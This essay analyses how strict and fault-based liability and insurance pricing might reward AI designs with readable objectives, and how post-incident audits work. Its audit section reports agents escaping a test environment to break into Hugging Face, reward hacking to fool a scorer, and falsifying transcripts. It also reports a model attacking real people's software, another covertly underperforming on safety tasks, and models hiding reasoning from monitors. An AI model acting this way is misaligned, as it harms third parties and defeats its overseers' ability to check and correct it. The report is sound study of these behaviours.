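# Liability and insurance pricing as incentives for inspectable AI designs

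## What an inspectable AI design is, and how liability and insurance could pay for one

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Liability insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes over that duty for a fee. Both put a price on accidents, so they can influence how a company builds its products. Both have also moved close to the centre of AI policy in the United States. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks argue that existing liability law would do more for safety than new rules.

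A narrower question is whether that pressure would lead a developer to choose one way of building an AI system over another. In an inspectable design, the system acts on an objective that people can read, check and edit. An opaque design is usually a network trained end to end (as one piece, from raw input to final action). Its objective is spread across its parameters, the many numbers that training adjusts, so people have to infer it.

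### Two purchasing agents

Suppose a hotel chain lets software buy its supplies. The software orders 400 cheap space heaters that lack a safety certificate, and one catches fire and burns a guest.

In one version of the story, the agent follows a written list that gives up to 60 points for price, 30 for delivery date and 10 for safety certification, and sets a hard limit on total spending. It scores every offer and orders the one with the most points. An investigator who opens the list can see that a modest discount could outweigh certification, and can make certification mandatory before the next order. In the other version, the agent is a trained network that ordered the same heaters from the same web page, but it has no list to open. It may have given certificates too little weight, misread the page, or favoured whatever was in the top row.

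Placement in the top row is a realistic explanation for an AI agent's choice of product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three language models of that year shop in a mock online store that showed eight products at a time. The researchers randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and badges, and estimated from nearly 4,000 choices per model how much each feature counted. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For that model and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price. Telling the models to ignore position barely helped, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Newer models may well no longer have these biases, but finding out would take the same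 sort of experiment.

Agents with written goals exist in commerce too. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, described negotiating software that the startup Pactum supplied to Walmart. Before negotiations began, the customer answered questions about the terms it wanted on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, the trade-offs it would accept, and its red lines. Those answers set the software's goals. Even in this fairly legible product, though, the tactics were learned, as the system tried different strategies and improved with each negotiation.

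Yann LeCun proposes a similar division for AI in general. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) describes agents that search for a sequence of actions to meet a task objective, subject to separate guardrail objectives that carry the safety constraints. The search relies on a world model, which LeCun defined in a lecture as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action (Brown University, 2026). An earlier outline, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, puts the cost (the quantity the system tries to keep low) in its own module. A separate module is not necessarily readable, because if the developer trains the cost instead of writing it, the module is another network that the investigator has to interpret.

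### What an investigator can read

After the fire, an investigator might ask for the system's action log, its stated reasoning, or the objective it acted on. These are different kinds of evidence, and a developer can supply one without the others.

A log records what happened, such as pages visited, messages sent and payments made. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives an example that shows a log's limits. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 and not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, yet nothing links the charge to the task. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for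 a user to keep real-time records of their actions. Either hotel agent could comply, because an opaque system can keep as good a log as any other, so a rule of this kind doesn't require an inspectable design.

Payment companies have gone further with signed mandates, which are cryptographic records of what the user asked for and approved. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, points out that a signature proves what the user authorised, but not whether the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest.

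Stated reasoning is the account a system gives of its own choice, before or after acting. Many language models produce pages of it, and it is easy to read, but it is hard to know whether it describes what drove the choice. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that inspection amounts to more than rationalisation after the fact only if the system's outputs respond to the reasons it gives. If the network's stated reason for buying the heaters is their price, one can raise the price and see whether it still buys them. Allouah and colleagues asked their models to explain each purchase, but estimated what mattered from the randomised choices. The oversight paper adds that the developer must retain enough reasoning for each action, in a form that the responsible person can get through.

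Unlike the opaque design, the inspectable one provides the objective itself. Researchers try to recover objectives from trained networks. The method in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) compares checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training, and searches for goals that a person can understand and on which the model's performance changes predictably. It needs the full series of checkpoints, which an outside investigator would have to get from the developer if the model is proprietary.

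### When the written objective is not the one at work

Even a readable list can mislead, because something has to turn it into orders, and that something is often learned.

A developer might use the 60-30-10 list only to grade a network during training, and then ship the network. An investigator could read the list, but developers choose only the objective they train on and cannot directly specify the one a trained system may come to pursue. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls making the two match the inner alignment problem. The two objectives can differ because they have to agree only on the training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains this with the example of human evolution, which "optimised" people for leaving offspring, yet people use contraception. If certified heaters always stood in the top row during training, a network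 that preferred the top row would have scored perfectly, and the fault would appear on the first page with a different layout.

A subtler case is an agent that does consult the list at every purchase but depends on learned components around it. One network might shortlist the offers, and another might judge from a photograph whether a heater carries a certificate. The agent then ranks the offers as the list specifies, and the error comes from the networks that supplied the inputs.

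So the investigator has to read the list and also establish that it governs the action. A fair first check is to edit the list so that certification is a hard limit, rerun the order, and see whether uncertified heaters disappear. To allow this kind of repair, *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes learning a reward (a score for good behaviour) separately from the policy that selects actions, so that people can audit and patch the reward. The reward is then inspectable, but if the developer trains a policy network against it, the system's behaviour can again differ from what the reward specifies. Inspectability therefore comes in degrees, and a developer can advertise more of it than the product has.

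### The law and the insurance, in plain terms

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets an injured person make the injurer pay, even if the two have no contract. The burned guest had no contract with the agent's developer, so a claim against the developer would start with tort law.

Such a claim is ordinarily based on negligence, or fault-based liability, under which the injurer pays only if the victim shows that the injurer took less care than the law requires. In the United Kingdom, the claimant must establish a duty of care, a breach of it, harm caused by the breach, and a loss (*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, 2026). The duty covers harm that one could reasonably foresee. This condition is hard to apply to AI agents, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and the person who typed the prompt could not have predicted them all.

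Strict liability applies regardless of how much care someone took. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) uses the stock example of a tiger's owner, who in many jurisdictions must pay anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions the owner took.

Product liability, the law under which makers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, mixes strict liability with liability based on fault. American tort law made it strict in the mid-twentieth century because victims struggled to prove manufacturers' negligence. For design defects (flaws in the plan of a product, which every unit shares), the law has since moved back towards fault, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), and a claimant now has to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. It is uncertain whether product liability covers the hotel's agent. *The Stick,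 the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) notes that American jurisdictions have typically classed stand-alone software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability.

A company that fears such claims can buy insurance. In underwriting, the insurer decides whether to take on a risk, on what terms and at what price, called the premium. Underwriters normally work from the claims history of similar customers. When a risk looks too uncertain at the existing terms, insurers raise the premium, attach conditions or narrow the cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) traces this pattern through motor, environmental and cyber insurance. The bluntest way to narrow cover is an exclusion, a clause that removes a whole kind of loss from the policy. In late 2025 the insurer WR Berkley sought an exclusion for "any actual or alleged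 use" of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*.

*Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes insurance, which decides who pays, from tort law, which decides who is responsible and why. It warns that insurance without a finding of responsibility invites moral hazard, in which a party takes less care because someone else bears its losses. A developer whom no court would hold liable also has little reason to buy liability cover, and without cover, premiums can't influence its designs.

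### Four ways the money could arrive

The most direct saving comes from preventing repeat accidents. The developer's other customers run the same agent, so the fault that burned one guest is also present in other buildings. With a written list, the developer can correct the weight everywhere at once. With the network, it can add an instruction or retrain, but it then has to test whether the fault is gone, and the position experiments show that a plain instruction may not be enough. The saving shrinks if investigators can seldom trace an accident to an objective, and how often they can is an empirical question. The saving also depends on the liability rule. A strictly liable developer gains from every accident it avoids, but under negligence it gains only from those for which a court would have found it careless.

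Inspectability might also improve the developer's position in court. Haykel argues that openness about design choices and safety methods would help judges decide what reasonable care in AI development looks like, and a developer with a sensible, well-kept list could show that it met the standard. The list in the heater case is not sensible. It gives fire safety ten points, which the guest's lawyer could use as strong evidence against the developer, while the maker of the opaque agent has no such list to hand over. Inspectability could therefore hurt a developer in court as easily as help it, depending on who must prove what.

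Insurance premiums could also reward inspectable designs. Dennis Bertram, head of European cyber insurance at Mosaic, which had declined to underwrite large language models such as ChatGPT, told the Financial Times, "It's too much of a black box." Taken at face value, his remark suggests demand for an inspectable product. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should reward well-run customers, as they do in cyber insurance, instead of excluding AI. But CSIS is more specific about what insurers cannot see, which is what models their customers run and for what purposes, how the customers govern them, and whether the claimed controls exist. A customer could provide all of this information about an opaque system. If underwriters base premiums on a governance questionnaire, the form in which the system stores its objective may never affect the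 price.

The last channel is the division of blame among the developer, the deployer (here the hotel chain) and the user (the employee who typed the request). Wagman lists five parties who could bear the loss from a bad purchase, including the merchant and the payment provider, and notes that no rule yet determines which of them bears it. A written list with a record of edits would show whether the 10 points were the developer's default or the hotel's own setting. Part of the developer's gain is only a transfer, since someone else pays each dollar it avoids, but everyone saves on legal fees. Wagman adds that risk that can be assigned can also be priced and insured, so clearer blame could make insurance cheaper.

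A developer that can plausibly blame the user may also prefer that nobody be able to read what its agent was pursuing. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without permission, after Fowler had logged it into a grocery account. In four American states and the District of Columbia, Haykel notes, a claimant who bears even one percent of the fault recovers nothing, and in 33 other states the claim fails once the claimant's share reaches 50 or 51 percent. Contracts can also weaken the incentive to make agents inspectable, because a developer that has promised to pay a customer's losses regardless of fault may save nothing by proving that the customer was at fault. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's 2026 prospectus disclosed uncapped indemnities,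 which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

### The adoption test

These savings come with a performance penalty, meaning the capability, speed or revenue a developer gives up by choosing the inspectable design. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, finds that planning with explicit limits and checkable intermediate steps typically trades autonomy and optimality for predictability. Once certification is a hard limit, the hotel's agent will lose some good heaters to a competitor's agent because it cannot verify their paperwork.

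A developer chooses the inspectable design only if the combined savings from the four channels exceed the performance penalty. Some of the four may be negative, as the courtroom example shows. Only money that reaches the developer counts. If the hotel chain's premium falls because its purchasing agent is easy to audit, the developer benefits only if the chain will pay more for the software. The penalty also affects every sale, while most of the savings arise only if there is an accident.

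The incentive also depends on the size of the accident. A company is judgment-proof to the extent that it cannot pay the damages it might owe, and the damages it cannot pay do not deter it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Once damages exceed what the policy and the developer's own assets can cover, further harm adds nothing to the savings side of the test, so the largest accidents give a developer the least reason, per dollar of damage, to make its system's objective readable.

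## What an audit after an incident can establish

After the heater fire, the guest, the hotel chain and the developer would all want to know why the agent chose those heaters. A post-incident audit tries to establish what the system did and what goal it was pursuing. The method is still new. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) noted that the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI called for a "root cause analysis" of incidents, but that the EU had not yet described how to conduct one. A year later, The Decoder reported that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was urging AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind their agents' worst behaviour and how training produced those motives.

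Incidents that came to light in July 2026 show how investigators work in practice. OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic found that its Claude models had attacked real systems during exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, records 10 runs out of 122 in which agents acted against real people or organisations. In the worst of them, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. All these models are opaque designs, and they were running with some safeguards switched off, so their rates of bad behaviour are a poor guide to ordinary products, though the steps the investigators took apply more readily to them.

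### Freezing the evidence

An investigator first needs the model version, instructions, tools and settings in use at the time of the accident, along with the logs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing users can materially change how likely a system is to fail. For the hotel's agent, the investigator would also want the web page as it looked on the day of the order.

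After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI shut down the family of models involved and secured the weights (the learned parameters). Six days later, it found one more copy still running. Logs also need protection, including from the system they describe. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors read. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. An inspectable design has the same weakness if the agent can write to the file that holds its objective.

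### Reconstructing the actions

The next step is to work out who did what and when, which is difficult mostly because there is so much material. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They used AI agents for much of the reading, but describe them as often unreliable. They also used roughly $400,000 in API credits (metered access to models), which OpenAI supplied free.

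Anthropic had trouble finding its incidents. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one. A wider search started with 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

A readable objective would hardly shorten this step, because a list of what an agent values doesn't record what the agent did.

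### Testing rival explanations

An investigator can rerun the order, changing one thing at a time, to tell apart possible explanations for the heater purchase, such as a misread page or a preference for the top row.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false belief had caused the attack in the AISI incident. During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If it attacked because it believed this, correcting the belief should have stopped it. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with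 simulated tools so that it could not harm anyone, and separately asked it about the target.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also told it explicitly not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. So the false belief can't fully explain the attacks, and asking the system what it thought of its conduct would have misled the investigator. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm, though the size of this gap depended on how the researchers worded the question.

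Anthropic ran similar tests on its own incidents and found different causes behind similar attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. Mythos 5 barely responded to clearer evidence and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Stating the exercise's limits more clearly might therefore have corrected Opus 4.7's behaviour but not Mythos 5's.

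Reruns also show that a single log can make a model look safer than it is. A third Anthropic model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but on most reruns it kept going.

The method works only if the model behaves in a rerun as it would in a real situation. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it too often recognised that it was in a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about its own replications for the same reason.

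### Naming the objective

In the last step, the investigator states which objective best explains the system's behaviour and how confident they are. Inquiries into opaque systems are weakest at this step.

In July Anthropic reported that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. After the fuller inquiry it withdrew that account and regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the attacks to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. These terms describe the behaviour well but don't explain what caused it. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause. It also used interpretability methods, which study the activity inside a network instead of its words,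 but found only weak evidence that the model's statements were at times more confident than its internal state.

OpenAI established more, largely because it could review its training records. It concluded that the agents were reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another while looking for workarounds. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that this probing became more common as one training run progressed.

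Even so, the two inquiries into the break-in reached different conclusions about its purpose. According to OpenAI, the agents wanted to find solutions online, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In both explanations the agents were trying to get a passing score by cheating, which may be precise enough for OpenAI to decide what to change in training but is less useful for predicting what the agents would break into next. OpenAI's *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks* (November 2026), an inquiry into a model that did worse on safety research without saying so, did not find the exact cause.

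### An audit with a known answer

In a real incident, nobody can check the auditor's conclusion against the truth. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem by planting an objective in a language model themselves. They trained the model on documents describing made-up flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a set of habits.

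Four teams that did not know the objective then had three days to investigate. Three found it by using interpretability, questioning the model and searching the training data. The fourth did not find it, and could only query the model from outside, with no access to the training data.

So auditors can sometimes recover an objective from an opaque system, and quickly. But this was one model with one planted objective, and an investigator after a real accident can't assume there is a single, clear objective to find. The result also suggests that access matters a great deal. An expert working for the burned guest would start with only the access the fourth team had, unless the developer granted more or a court ordered it.

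### How much assurance an auditor can give

Brundage and colleagues define a scale of access with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far an outsider can rely on an audit of a frontier AI company. Their cost figures are loose estimates, and their dates are forecasts from January 2026. The forecasts for the top two levels assume large investments soon.

| Level | Typical access | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost | Readiness |
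|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
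| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

According to these forecasts, only the first two of the four levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, should be within reach by late 2026. This limits how far anyone can rely on an audit in a dispute, because auditors at AAL-1 take most of what the company tells them at face value, and those at AAL-2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

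The levels depend on access, duration and independence, not on how the system stores its objective. A developer with an opaque model can reach AAL-2 as easily as any other developer, so a buyer or regulator who asks only for a level does not reward inspectability. AAL-3 might reward it indirectly, because the auditor's methods at that level include comprehensive interpretability research. If the objective is already readable, some of that research is unnecessary and the audit should cost less.

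### What a readable objective would change

With the inspectable hotel agent, the investigator can read the weight on certification and, if the developer kept a record of edits, see who set it. Rerunning the agent once with an edited list then provides strong evidence that the list determined the order.

Other questions stay open because their answers depend on learned components, such as the networks that shortlist offers, check photographs for certificates or predict delivery dates. The investigator has to test these as one would an opaque system, by varying the inputs and seeing how the outputs change, although each component is smaller and has a narrower job.

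If the AISI incident had involved an agent with a written rule against attacking anyone outside the exercise, an investigator could have confirmed in minutes that the rule existed. It would have been harder to establish why the agent treated a real person as simulated, because that judgement would have come from a learned model of the world. If the design passed the judgement to the planner as a separate, recorded value, the investigator could still have seen whether the agent had classed the person as simulated, or had classed the person as real and attacked anyway. With Mythos 5, researchers had to infer this from statements that did not match its actions.

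This comparison is based on how the designs work, not on matched audits of both kinds. It suggests that a readable objective saves the most effort in the last step and the repair, some in testing explanations, and very little in the first two steps.

### Whether logs and interpretability are cheap substitutes

A developer could offer better records instead of adopting the new architecture. Good logs cost little compared with a redesign, and they would be enough for many purposes because they establish what happened and often who gave which instruction.

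Written reasoning is the most informative part of those logs for an opaque model, and it is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers follow an AI system are weakening, some of them faster than expected according to the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). One measure is how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing anything down, since unwritten reasoning never reaches the log. According to AISI figures given in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told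 to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought.

Interpretability isn't yet enough on its own. It helped teams looking for a planted objective, but it gave Anthropic only weak evidence about a real incident. Reruns have been more useful so far, but they require the preserved model, many samples and a setting that the model treats as real.

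Even with these faults, the substitutes are likely to be cheaper for a large developer. If a company with $1 billion in yearly sales lost 1% of them because an inspectable design performed worse, it would lose $10 million every year, or 25 times the value of the API credits METR used. It would pay for a deep audit only after a serious incident.

A developer that chooses an opaque system gives up a firm answer to what the system was pursuing, and an objective it can correct directly. It also gives up a convenient way to satisfy outsiders, since handing over a scoring list exposes far less of the business than opening up weights and training data. A developer would pay for those advantages if a court or an insurer insisted on knowing the objective. If they ask only what the system did and whether the developer has since tested a fix, a developer with an opaque system and good logs can usually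 answer them.

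## How strict and fault-based liability change the value of inspectability

How much a readable objective is worth to a developer depends on whether liability is strict or based on negligence, because a court has to judge how careful the developer was only under negligence. Economists compare the two rules with a simple model of how much care an injurer chooses to take. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out this model and its main extensions.

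### The standard model of care

Let x be what a developer spends on care, such as testing and monitoring. Let p(x) be the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm if one happens. More care makes an accident less likely, but each further dollar helps less than the one before. The total cost to society is the care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)H

The best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. Beyond x*, an extra dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of harm.

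A strictly liable developer pays for both its spending on care, x, and the expected harm, p(x)H, so it chooses x*, the spending that minimizes the sum. Under negligence, the developer pays for harm only if it spent less than the court's threshold, called due care. If the threshold is x*, the developer again spends x*. Spending more is a waste because it already escapes liability. If it spends less, it pays x + p(x)H, which is at least x* + p(x*)H and therefore more than x* alone.

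Suppose the developer of the hotel's agent can spend nothing, $1 million or $3 million a year on testing, and that the expected harm is $8 million, $4 million or $3 million respectively. Testing and expected harm together total $8 million, $5 million and $6 million, so x* is $1 million. A strictly liable developer spends that $1 million and expects to pay another $4 million in damages. Under negligence, the developer spends the same $1 million but pays no damages, so the people its agent hurts bear the expected $4 million in harm.

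The two rules produce the same care, but a safer design is worth more to the developer under strict liability. Suppose an inspectable version of the agent would cut the remaining harm from $4 million to $3 million a year with the same testing. A strictly liable developer would save $1 million a year, while a careful developer under negligence would save nothing because it wouldn't have to pay for that harm anyway. If courts made no mistakes, negligence would give a careful developer no reason to choose an inspectable design, unless courts counted the design itself as part of due care.

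Courts also need more information to apply negligence than strict liability. Shavell notes that strict liability requires them to observe only the harm, while negligence requires them to establish how much care the injurer took and how much would have been best. Courts can't include a precaution in the negligence standard if they can't observe it, so injurers neglect it under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. With an opaque AI system, some of the most important care may be similarly hard to observe, such as whether the developer noticed what its training was rewarding. An inspectable design would let courts see more of this care, which would be good for victims but unwelcome to a developer that takes less care than the standard requires.

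### Why courts judge care more easily than activity

A driver can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, called the amount of driving the "activity level" and showed that negligence fails to control it. Careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so they take trips worth less than the expected harm.

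For an AI developer, the activity level might be the number of agents it puts into service. Suppose due care costs $100 a year for each hotel the agent serves and still leaves $50 of expected harm, and one more hotel would bring in $120 before those costs. Under negligence the developer counts only the $100 and signs the hotel up, but under strict liability it also counts the $50 of expected harm, so it turns the hotel down.

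A court can judge care by asking which tests the developer skipped and what they would have cost. Judging activity is harder because the court would have to decide how many hotels the agent ought to serve, which depends on what each hotel gains. Shavell suggests that this difficulty may justify defining negligence by care alone.

Under a fault-based rule, courts may or may not examine a developer's choice between an inspectable and an opaque design. To blame a developer for its architecture, a court would have to compare the product with one that may never have existed, and weigh lost performance against safety. The American test for design defects does involve such comparisons, since it requires a reasonable alternative design. But if judges find them too hard in AI cases, they will leave architecture out of the fault inquiry, as they do the number of trips a driver makes, and only strict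 liability will give the developer a reason to choose the safer design.

Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on a California working group's draft report about frontier AI policy, argue that a strength of liability in general is that it leaves the choice of precautions to AI companies, which are often best placed to find cheap ones. This applies most fully to strict liability, since under negligence a precaution saves the developer money only if a court recognises it. However, Shavell describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability applied mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. *Law Proofing the Future* considers a truly strict regime for AI viable, and perhaps cheaper to litigate, but acknowledges that tort law has mostly not moved in that direction.

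### Adding the choice of design

The result that both rules produce the best level of care depends on ideal conditions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists them, including perfect information, no market failures and courts that work properly. In practice courts make mistakes, and claimants often can't prove what happened. A developer's expected damages under negligence are then

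accidents × harm per accident × chance that the claimant proves fault

An inspectable design lowers the number of accidents under both strict liability and negligence. Under negligence, it also changes the chance that a claimant can prove fault, and whether that chance rises or falls depends on what the evidence reveals. This second effect is absent under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault.

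In this hypothetical example, each accident does $10 million of harm. The opaque design has 2.0 accidents a year. The inspectable design has 1.6, because its developer can correct a bad objective before it causes more accidents.

| Rule and developer | Opaque design: expected damages | Inspectable design: expected damages | Yearly value of inspectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20m | $16m | +$4.0m |
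| Negligence, careless developer | $4m (20% chance of proof) | $9.6m (60%) | −$5.6m |
| Negligence, careless developer, burden of proof shifts to it if the design is opaque | $16m (80%) | $9.6m (60%) | +$6.4m |
| Negligence, careful developer | $4m (20%, by court error) | $1.6m (10%) | +$2.4m |

Avoiding accidents saves the careless developer only $0.8 million, because it would have paid for just one in five of them. Its readable list also raises the chance that fault is proved in the 1.6 accidents that still happen from 20% to 60%, which costs it $6.4 million. In the hotel case, this list gives fire safety ten points out of a hundred.

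If the developer of an opaque system has to prove that it took care, it can no longer benefit from the claimant's lack of evidence. In the example, that developer loses 80% of cases, and even a careless developer does better with an inspectable design. Legal systems differ on whether and when they shift the burden of proof to the developer.

A careful developer benefits by avoiding accidents for which a court might mistakenly have blamed it, and by having records to show when an accident does happen.

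However, this gain depends heavily on how many accidents a readable objective prevents, which nobody has yet measured for AI agents. In this example, an inspectable design prevents a fifth of accidents, so it lowers the developer's damages under negligence only if it raises the chance of proof by less than a quarter, say from 20% to just under 25%. If it prevented half of all accidents, the chance of proof could nearly double without raising the developer's damages.

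The careful and the careless developer also pay the same $4 million in expected damages if their systems are opaque, because the court can't tell which one took care. A careless developer could cut its expected damages to $1.6 million by adopting the inspectable design and starting to take care. This would save money if the extra care and the performance penalty together cost less than $2.4 million a year.

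### What the example leaves out

Even a strictly liable developer pays only if the claimant can show that its system caused the harm. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) describes opacity as one of the most serious obstacles to proving causation, in both fault and product-defect claims. If opacity defeats one strict liability claim in five, the opaque developer in the example pays $16 million, the same as the inspectable one, so inspectability no longer saves $4 million. This is unlikely to matter for the heaters, since the order log links the agent to the fire, but it could matter a great deal if an AI system was one of several influences on a doctor's diagnosis.

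Fault also often depends on whether the developer could have foreseen the error. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2023), in *The law and economics of AI liability*, examine how hard it is to prove fault when producers can hardly foresee a system's errors and users' monitoring duties are hard to define. An inspectable design makes some errors easier to foresee. Anyone who reads the hotel agent's list could predict the heater order, so the developer would struggle to claim that it was a surprise, whereas the maker of the network might honestly say so.

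Opacity can also deter victims from suing. In Shavell's model, a victim sues if the harm exceeds the cost of suing. If proof is uncertain, the victim has to compare that cost with the expected award. A $1 million claim with a 20% chance of success has an expected award of $200,000, which would not pay for even the most limited audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale. If an inspectable design raises the chance to 60%, the expected award is $600,000, and the evidence probably costs less to collect. The example therefore understates how much a careless developer gains from opacity when its system causes many small harms.

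Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. A negligence case is likely to cost more than a strict liability case because the two sides have to argue about care and are less likely to settle. If a readable objective ended that argument early, a careful developer would save legal fees on top of the $2.4 million.

Courts could also apply strict liability to opaque systems and negligence to inspectable ones. *Acting with AI* proposes a framework for assigning responsibility that works best if courts can reconstruct how a person and an AI system planned an action together, and accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where that evidence is unavailable. Under this split, the opaque developer in the example would pay $20 million. Switching to an inspectable design would save a careful developer $18.4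 million and a careless one $10.4 million, compared with $4 million if strict liability applied to everyone. The savings are larger because the developer would also avoid paying damages for some of the accidents that still happen, 90% of those damages if it is careful and 40% if it is careless.

### The incentive to learn about one's own risk

Developers often don't know how dangerous their systems are, as this section has so far assumed they do, and an inspectable design can help them find out before anyone gets hurt. Shavell analysed the incentive to find out in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014) summarises his argument that strict liability leads injurers to acquire the right amount of information and then to take the right care. Under negligence,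 the result depends on how the rule treats an injurer who did not investigate the risk.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the hotel agent has a fault that will do $10 million of harm, and that a recall to correct it costs $3 million. A developer that can't tell whether the fault is there won't order a recall, because the expected harm is only $2 million. A developer that can read the agent's objective orders a recall only if it finds the fault, so it spends $0.6 million on average. Under strict liability, being able to read the objective is therefore worth $1.4 million.

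Under Shavell's "complete" negligence rule, failing to become informed is itself negligent. The developer that didn't look then pays for the harm, so looking is again worth $1.4 million. But if a court judges the developer only by what it knew, the developer that didn't look pays nothing, because a $3 million recall would not have been reasonable to prevent an expected $2 million of harm. The developer that looks has to pay for a recall whenever it finds the fault. Looking therefore costs it $0.6 million on average, and the opaque design is cheaper even if the two perform equally well.

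The doctrine of wilful blindness, which *Operational Agency* (2026) mentions, could limit this strategy. Under it, the law treats people as knowing about wrongdoing if they deliberately avoided confirming a high probability of it. But a one-in-five chance may not count as high, and a developer that chose an opaque design for its performance was not obviously avoiding knowledge.

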